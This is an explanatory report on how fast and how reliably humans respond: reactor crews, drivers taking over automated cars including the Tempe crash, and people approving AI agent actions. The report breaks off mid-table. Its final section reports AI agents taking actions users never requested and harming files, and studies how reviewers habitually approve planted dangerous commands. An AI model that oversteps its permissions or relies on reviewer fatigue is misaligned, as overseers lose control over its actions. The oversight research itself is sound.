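The most direct test of these methods is to compare their predictions with how crews perform. The International HRA Empirical Study did this at the Halden Reactor Project's research simulator in Norway, where up to 14 crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents. Without seeing the results, about a dozen teams of analysts using different methods predicted which actions would be difficult, why, and how often crews would fail.

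The accidents were leaks from a broken steam generator tube and complete losses of feedwater, each in a simple and a complex version. In the simple tube leak, one of 14 crews failed to isolate the damaged steam generator within the time limit. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak were missing, and seven crews missed the limit. Crews in both versions had comparable training, so the difference came mainly from how hard the leak was to diagnose.

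The analysts' predictions for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method was clearly the best. Many teams had trouble predicting how the crews would get into difficulty, for example by following a reasonable path through the procedures that took too long. In a later study on a US plant's simulator, more than one team applied the same method and their results still differed, so the choice of method explained only part of the variation.

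The benchmark can show whether a method identifies the difficult actions, but it can't confirm small probabilities. If all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The crews also knew that they were in a simulator and that something would go wrong.

Hunter and colleagues supported their narrower spread with a preliminary analysis that used timing data from both studies. They also cite simulator evidence that failed instruments greatly increase the differences between crews. A spread measured in straightforward accidents may therefore be too narrow for accidents with failed instruments, where slow responses are most likely.

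### Disagreement between analysts

The NRC developed the IDHEAS methods partly because results varied enough between analysts, and between methods, to change regulatory decisions. Franklin and colleagues report that NRC offices that used IDHEAS-ECA concluded that it had considerably reduced the variation between analysts.

Their own study shows that large differences can remain in Pt. Before agreeing on final values, each of the three analysts estimated the escape times separately. The table shows the resulting values of Pt. In the other two scenarios, the worker must cover 30 metres to reach an exit.

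| Scenario | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined space | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 |
| Large room | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Outdoor area | 0.13 | 0.036 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

For the large room, one analyst estimated a 1 in 100 chance of a late escape and another estimated a 1 in 2 chance, although all three analysts used the same method and the same description of the room. For the final analysis, they combined the shortest and longest estimates from the whole group, which produced a wider range but didn't show which analyst was closest to the truth.

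The method at least shows where the disagreement lies. Franklin and colleagues note that measured times would make the analysis more accurate. In their scenarios, the facility holds a release drill every two years. Timing workers as they leave during these drills would replace much of the guesswork about how long they take to reach and open the door. A drill would reveal less about whether a worker would abandon a half-finished task in a real leak.

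### Short estimates and time pressure

Critics can also argue that estimates of the time required tend to be too short. In a walk-through, operators know which task they are timing, much as the pilots in the Flight 1549 simulations knew that the engines would fail. The measured time may include the operators' movements but not the delays caused by surprise, false starts and other alarms. In the tank example, if the true median is 80 seconds instead of 60, Pt rises from 17% to 29%.

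The NRC tries to prevent this with checklists of what can take time. Its software doesn't accept a single number for the time required, so analysts have to consider variation. These safeguards help, but an analyst can complete the checklist and still choose a median that is too short. Recorded times can also be too long because, as Chang notes, they include crews that made errors and recovered.

The method defines Pt to cover crews that work correctly at a normal pace but run out of time, and Pc to cover crews that have enough time and make a mistake. A short time available raises Pt directly, and the analyst may also increase Pc because people under pressure make more mistakes. Another objection is that this may count time pressure twice, but under the method's definitions it does not, because Pt and Pc cover different failures.

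Pt is calculated for a crew working at a normal pace, but a crew that hurries may finish sooner and make more of the mistakes included in Pc. Using both adjustments in full therefore probably overstates the risk somewhat. The effect is small in the confined-space case, where removing the weights for time pressure would lower Pc from 0.197 to 0.182.

Double counting is a more serious concern with hesitation. In the harder feed-and-bleed case, Hunter and colleagues raised Pc because the crew might delay the decision, and widened the distribution of response times because of similar delays. An analyst can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts towards each probability. For example, starting feed and bleed late could count only towards Pt, and never starting it only towards Pc.

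### When the two times are linked

The basic formula for Pt treats the time required and the time available as independent, but the same accident often affects both. A larger leak may leave less time and also set off more alarms, which slows the diagnosis, so crews tend to need more time when they have less. But a larger leak can also be easier to recognise, in which case crews respond faster when they have less time.

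For two lognormal times with a correlation of ρ between their logarithms, the formula becomes

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(median available / median required) / √(σr² + σa² − 2ρσrσa))

where σr and σa are the log standard deviations of the time required and the time available. The table applies it to the tank example.

| Correlation | Meaning | Pt |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Less time available tends to mean a slower response | 21% |
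| 0 | Independent | 17% |
| 0.5 | Less time available tends to mean a faster response | 10% |

The highest of these results is about twice the lowest, and analysts rarely have the data to estimate the correlation. They can often avoid the problem by treating small and large leaks as separate scenarios, each with its own two distributions.

The time available for an action can also depend on how quickly the crew completed earlier ones, as the NRC notes. Suppose that an operator has to complete two actions within 240 seconds, each with a median of 60 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. If the two times are independent, about 8% of attempts take too long. If an operator who is slow on the first action is equally slow on the second, about 12% do. An analyst who instead gave each action its own limit of 120 seconds, and treated the times as independent, would find at least one action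 late in 23% of attempts, because time saved on one action could not be used for the other.

Dynamic methods, which Idaho National Laboratory and others are developing, simulate the plant and the crew together. A delay at one step changes the water level, the alarms and the time left for the next step, so the simulation links the steps without a separate correlation. But the analyst needs a distribution of times for every step and must decide whether a crew that is slow at one step will also be slow at later ones. Simulator studies usually include too few crews to establish either the distributions or whether slowness persists.

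### Missing data for new reactors

New reactor designs worsen the shortage of data because they rely more on automation and digital controls. *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (Radziszewski and Sakurahara, 2026) reviewed work on microreactors published from 2020 to 2025 and found only eight publications that analysed human error quantitatively. Only one of these used a formal human reliability method, and it did so in a simplified form. The database behind IDHEAS-ECA comes mainly from simulators and other sources for conventional reactors.

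They also argue that NRC guidance on uncertainty concentrates on Pt and covers Pc too little. To see how uncertain Pc might be, they built a simplified version of the calculation and applied it to 21 rows of invented data structured like the real database. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values for each base probability and weight, then uses the data to narrow those ranges.

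In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was between 1.9 and 3.6 times the 5th. The authors consider this spread comparable to the uncertainty in other parts of a plant's risk assessment, and estimate that the ratio could reach 5 to 10 for conditions with fewer than three data entries. They describe the results as preliminary and are now applying the approach to the real database.

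The result also depends on a limit they set in advance, that no weight could exceed 5. In the most uncertain case, one of the weights had no data, so its range was the one they had assumed. The weights that Franklin and colleagues reproduce from the NRC manual reach 10 for detecting a problem without a colleague to check, and 20 for precise work in extreme cold. A higher limit would have made that case more uncertain. The calculation also relies on the analyst having chosen the right failure modes and conditions, a choice that changed Pc fivefold in the feed-and-bleed example.

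## Automated driving: how long a driver takes to take back control

Researchers have timed thousands of people taking back control of automated cars, nearly always in simulators, so they have far more data than analysts of new reactors do. But these drivers may not have touched the controls for an hour, and when something goes wrong they have to notice it, understand the traffic and steer or brake within seconds.

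How much the driver must do depends on the level of automation, on a scale set by the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and spot any danger unaided. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, such as a sound with a message on a display. The driver only has to notice the request, but may know nothing about the traffic when it comes.

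### What the experiments found

Most experiments put drivers under time pressure, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In their simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it prompted them to take over. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports a simulated speed of 70 mph and takeover times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer on average, and their times varied more. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers urge designers to consider this whole range, not just the average.

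Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier experiments. The table shows the mean takeover times for the four most common time budgets. The time budget is how long the driver has to take over before the car reaches its limits.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time to do it. They may use the extra time sensibly, to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. But because the time required depends on the time available, as it can in a control room, an analyst can't take a mean from one time budget and apply it to another.

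The largest of these reviews is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019). They combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total and yielded 520 mean takeover times. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. To find out what causes the differences, they compared conditions within the same study.

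| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Car issues a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
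| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a display only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer review of 51 studies, reports that alerts cut takeover time by 65%. The 0.58-second reduction found by Zhang and colleagues is about a fifth of their average takeover time. The newer review also associates higher traffic volumes with takeovers about 11% faster, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower takeovers in traffic. These traffic results could both be right if drivers pause to look around when there is any traffic but hurry when there is a lot. For now, the evidence for the effect of a handheld device is better than the evidence for the effect of traffic.

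### The slow drivers behind the average

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, whom a mean doesn't describe. Zhang and colleagues give one clue to how slow they are. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median. If takeover times are lognormal, this ratio determines the log standard deviation σ:

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2), so σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48

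This spread is wider than the NRC's 0.28 for control room actions and close to Chang's 0.42 for long ones. The table applies it to the average takeover times of drivers with and without a handheld device.

| Drivers | Mean | Over 5 s | Over 7 s | Over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handheld device | 2.54 s | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s | 18% | 5% | 0.9% |

Holding a device adds about a second to the mean takeover time but makes a takeover of more than 7 seconds over five times as likely. These likelihoods are only illustrative, because the studies used different time budgets. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe, since a crash may come from an extreme case such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

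### First movement and regained control

In these studies, takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Many experimenters set the threshold at 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. The driver completes the corrective action only later, and a safety analysis must also consider whether that action was a good one.

A driver can have a short takeover time because they steered sharply without checking the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time may therefore indicate that the situation was already bad. Of two earlier reviews that they summarise, one judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate. Both figures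 are well above the average time to the first movement.

An analyst can keep timing and quality separate by multiplying two probabilities:

P(safe takeover) = P(first movement in time) × P(good control | first movement in time)

Suppose 99% of drivers touch the controls in time, but one in ten of those then brakes or swerves so hard that the car hits something. About 11% of takeovers fail, but researchers who recorded only takeover time would count only the 1% that were late. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish measures of takeover quality, such as the hardest braking and how close the car came to a collision.

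### Why volunteers respond faster

Volunteers in a simulator know they will have to take over, so, like the briefed pilots in the Flight 1549 tests, they are less surprised by the request, though they may not know exactly when it will come. Drivers respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request, and a full second faster when they have already taken over once. In 92 of the 129 studies, each person drove under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the driver's first, whereas a driver on the road may go months without a request.

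Some volunteers never react. The mean takeover time excludes them, just as the average delay for collision advisories excludes pilots who never respond, so an analyst has to find the probability that a driver responds elsewhere.

Simulators can also make people slower, because nobody gets hurt if they react late. But simulator realism may not be the main problem, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover time between simple simulators and the most realistic setups, which included five studies in real cars. Volunteers in real cars also know they are in an experiment. There is good evidence that expectation shortens takeovers, but no simple correction yet converts simulator times into road times.

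### When the clock starts

Takeover experiments measure response time from the moment the takeover request sounds. Real traffic often has no such clear starting point. If the car ahead slows gently for two seconds and then brakes hard, and the driver behind brakes 1.2 seconds after the hard braking begins, the response time is 3.2 seconds measured from the first slowing but 1.2 seconds measured from the hard braking. The same driver can therefore seem inattentive or alert, depending on which starting point is used.

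*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a solution that Engström and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo proposed in 2022. They measure response time from the moment the evidence begins to contradict what the driver expected. The driver then updates their beliefs as surprising evidence accumulates, until the evidence is strong enough to call for a response. Drivers expect a car to slow gently towards a red light, so timing starts only if the car does something unexpected.

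An invented example shows how expectations affect the delay. A driver sees a pedestrian walking towards the lane and believes there is a 1% chance that she will step into it. Every half-second that she keeps walking is four times as likely if she is going to cross as if she is going to stop, so it multiplies the odds by four:

| Time | Chance of crossing, starting from 1% | Chance of crossing, starting from 10% |
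|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 s | 4% | 31% |
| 1 s | 14% | 64% |
| 1.5 s | 39% | 88% |
| 2 s | 72% | 97% |

If both drivers brake once they think a crossing is more likely than not, the one who started at 10% brakes after 1 second and the other after 2 seconds, even though their reflexes are the same. This may be why volunteers who expect trouble respond sooner.

The starting point also matters when an analyst compares the time required with the time available. If both are measured from the same point, moving that point by two seconds changes both by two seconds, and the margin stays the same. But if the time required comes from a study that starts the clock late and the time available from one that starts it early, the margin will be too large. In the example of the braking car, it would include two seconds that the driver never had. A surprise-based clock avoids some of these mismatches,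 but it needs a model of what the driver expected, which nobody can observe directly.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The SUV was driving itself at about 44 mph while one operator supervised it from behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the vehicle's data with video of the operator.

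| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2–2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path |
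| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a bicycle fully in the SUV's path, with no room left to steer around it, and begins a 1-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The SUV hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

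Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber deliberately included the 1-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently when there was no need. During the delay, the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software would sound an alert and slow the vehicle gently, but it would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

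The design thus counted on the operator to see the hazard herself, take control and respond correctly. How much time she had depends on where the clock starts. When radar first detected the pedestrian, the SUV was 350 feet away, and investigators found that the operator had a clear line of sight. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 70 feet. She therefore had

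(350 − 70) feet / 65 feet per second ≈ 4.3 seconds

to start braking hard. If the clock starts when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, she had less than a tenth of a second. An attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian as a threat at the very first moment, so the surprise-based time available lies somewhere in between. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

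About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the same operator had taken over within about 3 seconds of an alert, which was close to the average in the experiments. In the crash, no alert came until 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had to detect the hazard herself, and she did not do so in time. While the vehicle was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console, where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An analyst who represented her by a takeover time of 3 seconds would have missed the main risk, which was that she would not detect a hazard without an alert.

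The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times with the vehicle driving itself. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and banned phones, but these rules did little to keep operators ready. Uber seldom checked the video from inside the vehicles, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one.

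Removing the 1-second delay would not have prevented the crash, because the software also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, assuming perfect sensors and no response from the driver. In these simulations, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the vehicle drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems, removed the delay and returned to two operators.

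### When the driver does nothing

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates oncoming traffic. It requires the car itself to deal with a driver who doesn't respond.

When the car can't continue driving itself, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It keeps driving while it waits and must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before doing this, unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure. It then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its own lane if it can't safely reach somewhere better, such as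 the hard shoulder.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during the minimum 10-second wait for the driver to respond, then another 160 while braking at the normal limit. For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must therefore issue the request at least 520 metres ahead to be able to stop before getting there. A sudden hazard, such as a load falling from a truck, may be closer than that, so the regulation requires the car to make emergency manoeuvres itself, with full braking if necessary, whether or not the driver has responded.

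The car must also check that the driver is available to respond. It must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it issues a takeover request after at most 15 seconds. If a driver falls asleep and the car takes the full 30 seconds to detect it, warns for the full 15 and then waits the minimum 10 after the request, it drives on for 55 seconds before it starts to stop. At top speed it covers about 2 kilometres in that time, and this delay is acceptable only because the car can drive safely without the driver until then.

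This design makes a late response much less dangerous than it was at Tempe. Most takeovers in the experiments took less than ten seconds, but some of the unhurried drivers that Eriksson and Stanton timed would have missed that deadline, and their cars would have begun to stop. The driver's response still matters because a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

The rules offer less protection against a bad response. Before the car hands over steering, it must check that the driver is in control of the wheel, for example by detecting hands on it. This confirms the driver's first movement, but a driver can hold the wheel without yet understanding the traffic.

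### The competent and careful driver

The regulation also requires the car to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, wherever it sets no specific requirement. For guidance, an annex provides models of how an attentive driver performs in critical situations. In such a model, the driver takes time to perceive the danger and more time to begin braking. At 130 km/h, the car travels another 18 metres for every extra half-second before braking. A slower model driver would prevent fewer crashes, so the car would have an easier standard to meet.

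*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes a careful driver, who recognises risks early, from a competent one, who handles the car well in a critical situation. The survey also warns that an overcautious model would make automated cars impractical, and that a less skilled driver would be too low a standard. Researchers can test a model by putting it in the driver's place in recorded near-crashes, as Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman did. A model that crashes where the real driver didn't is not competent enough, and one that brakes long before any real driver would may be too careful.

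The regulation's lane-change rules contain a simpler assumption about human delay. In an ordinary lane change, the automated car must not force a faster car behind it to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, assuming that car starts braking 1.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins. The assumed delay falls to 0.4 seconds if the automated car's sensors have had the other car in full view during at least a second of sideways movement. The two figures differ mainly because the shorter one is counted from a later point, and braking still starts at least 1.4 seconds after the sideways movement begins.

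The regulation also requires a gap of at least one second's travel between the cars. If the car behind is faster by Δv and the automated car travels at a constant speed v, the distance needed at the start of the manoeuvre is

gap = Δv × delay + Δv² / (2 × 3) + v × 1 second

With the automated car at 100 km/h and the car behind 30 km/h faster, this gives 43 metres for the shorter delay and 51 metres for the longer one. Both delays are fixed, and a driver behind who is looking at a phone may need much more room.

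A benchmark driver is a reasonable standard for how well a car should drive, but it poorly predicts how quickly the person inside will take over, because the benchmark driver is already attentive when the danger appears. An analyst who used the same delays for both purposes would repeat the mistake manufacturers made with the FAA's 4 seconds.

### The rules in 2026

UN Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original version limited automated driving to 60 km/h. A later version, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h. Countries that apply the regulation must accept approvals issued under the original version before September 2023, and must do so until 1 September 2027, so both kinds of approval remain valid in 2026.

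The European Union (EU) has separate rules for fully automated vehicles, which do not require systems to monitor whether a driver is available. For automated cars that still need a driver, the EU relies on the UN regulation.

The United States was not on the United Nations' 2023 list of contracting parties to the regulation. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that US federal policy gave only general guidance and no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and that some states had begun to write their own testing requirements.

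## Approving an AI agent's actions: delay, queues and habitual consent

An AI agent that asks permission before it acts can usually wait hours for an answer, whereas a car on a motorway can wait only seconds for its driver. A late answer therefore delays the agent's work but doesn't directly make it less safe. The delay can still affect safety indirectly, because people can avoid it by approving requests without much thought or by letting the agent ask less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a software practitioner who felt that the requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

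### How often people approve

Most data on real use is about programming agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent Claude Code. In manual approval mode, Claude Code asks the user before it takes actions such as running commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

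A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose one request in 100 is bad. One reviewer rejects 90% of the bad requests, and also 2.1% of the harmless ones because the reviewer would prefer a different approach. Another reviewer rejects only 10% of the bad requests and 2.9% of the harmless ones. Both approve 97% of all requests, although the first is nine times as likely to stop a bad one.

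Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests out of habit. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a user may reject a plan because they want the work done another way, so the 39% rate is a poor measure of how often users notice a danger.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that users are never asked to approve. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

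Users rely less on approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude does from when it starts until it stops.

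Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. If so, delay becomes a safety problem again, especially as the typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds. The interruptions are weak evidence that people watch closely. People interrupted most often to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%).

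There is less evidence from outside Anthropic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and some people who believe they read carefully may not.

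Accident reports show what can go wrong, but not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Planting a dangerous command

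Researchers can measure how well people catch bad requests only if they know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. In a safety analysis, that is a human error probability of about 86%.

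About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like growing habit or fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Developers protecting their own files may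 therefore catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has run the same test on them.

### Checking finished work

People also miss errors when they have plenty of time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they resolved the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results (39%). On the tasks where they failed, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

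Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but it also included time spent repairing it, so the difference doesn't show how much another minute of checking would help.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. To test the effect of time pressure, they set a time limit for half of the images in each session. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

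The time limit made the errors from such reversals larger, because the experts relied more on the AI, but it did not make the reversals more common. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some experts may have changed their answers anyway.

### When requests arrive faster than one person can read them

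If one person reviews requests from several agents, each request may also have to wait behind others. The simplest model of such a queue assumes that requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer handles them in order. Review times are also random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can clear μ requests an hour and λ arrive, then

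average time waiting and under review = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

The table applies this to a reviewer who can clear 60 requests an hour, or one a minute.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per request | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes | 3 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
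| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 45 requests an hour to 57, or by about a quarter, makes the average request take five times as long. Random arrivals come in clusters, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no spare time to clear the backlog after a cluster. If every review took exactly one minute, the averages would fall to 2.5 minutes at 45 requests an hour and 10.5 at 57, but they would still rise sharply near full capacity.

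*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states a simpler condition for real review, that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time the reviewer has. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a reviewer who meets it exactly, with 60 one-minute reviews an hour, has a queue that grows without limit.

The simple model ignores the fact that an agent stops making requests while it waits for a decision. Suppose 20 agents each work for an average of ten minutes between requests. Without any waiting, they would make 120 requests an hour, twice what the reviewer can handle. With waiting, the queue settles at about ten agents, so about half of them are idle at any moment and each request takes about ten minutes to get a decision. This gives the agents' owner a reason to want quicker reviews.

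### What quicker reviews cost

Reviewing faster shortens the queue, but it also gives the reviewer less chance to notice a problem. An invented example shows the trade. Suppose that 45 requests arrive each hour and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who kept looking at a dangerous request would take a minute on average to see the problem, and would be equally likely to see it at any moment. If reviews last s minutes on average, with the same random variation as before, the chance of catching it is

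P(catch) = s / (s + 1)

Over 1,000 hours, 45 dangerous requests arrive.

| Average review | Average time waiting and under review | Chance of catching a dangerous request | Dangerous requests approved in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 18 seconds | 20% | 36 |
| 30 seconds | 48 seconds | 33% | 30 |
| 60 seconds | 4 minutes | 50% | 22 or 23 |
| 75 seconds | 20 minutes | 56% | 20 |
| 80 seconds or more | Grows without limit | – | – |

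Lengthening the average review from 60 to 75 seconds stops two or three more dangerous requests in 1,000 hours, but adds 16 minutes to every request. The delay is visible all day, whereas a dangerous request arrives about once in 22 hours and the reviewer may never learn that they approved it. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in a model of people who check AI drafts. Each extra minute of review makes an error less likely to get through but delays every task behind it, so a careful check causes more total delay when the queue is longer.

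Some evidence of the same trade-off comes from real work. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. With less time, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. As the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes, the article also deals with automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

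These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands, so many of the approvals described here will remain outside Article 14.

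The article sets no maximum workload and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A reviewer with 57 requests an hour may have all the powers it lists and still lack the time to use them. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that people lose the skill to judge a task once the AI does it for them. It calls for rules that require overseers to show that they can override the system.

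### Asking only about consequential actions

Reviewers can spend longer on each request if agents send fewer. If the agents in the example sent 15 requests an hour instead of 45, the reviewer could spend two minutes on each and the average response time, including waiting, would still be four minutes. The chance of catching a dangerous request that reached the reviewer would rise from 50% to 67%. But the agents would now carry out the other 30 actions an hour without approval, so the change improves safety only if the filter that selects actions for review catches more than three-quarters of the dangerous ones (0.75 × 67% = 50%).

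A filter could plausibly remove most requests. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, although Claude classified each action in isolation. Reversibility is also an incomplete test, because an agent that reads private messages changes nothing but may still do harm.

Fewer permission requests did not lead to better decisions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking travel and answering email. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The table compares three ways of handling permission.

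| Arrangement | Requests per person | Total time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 142 s | 60% |
| Software allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 120 s | 54% |
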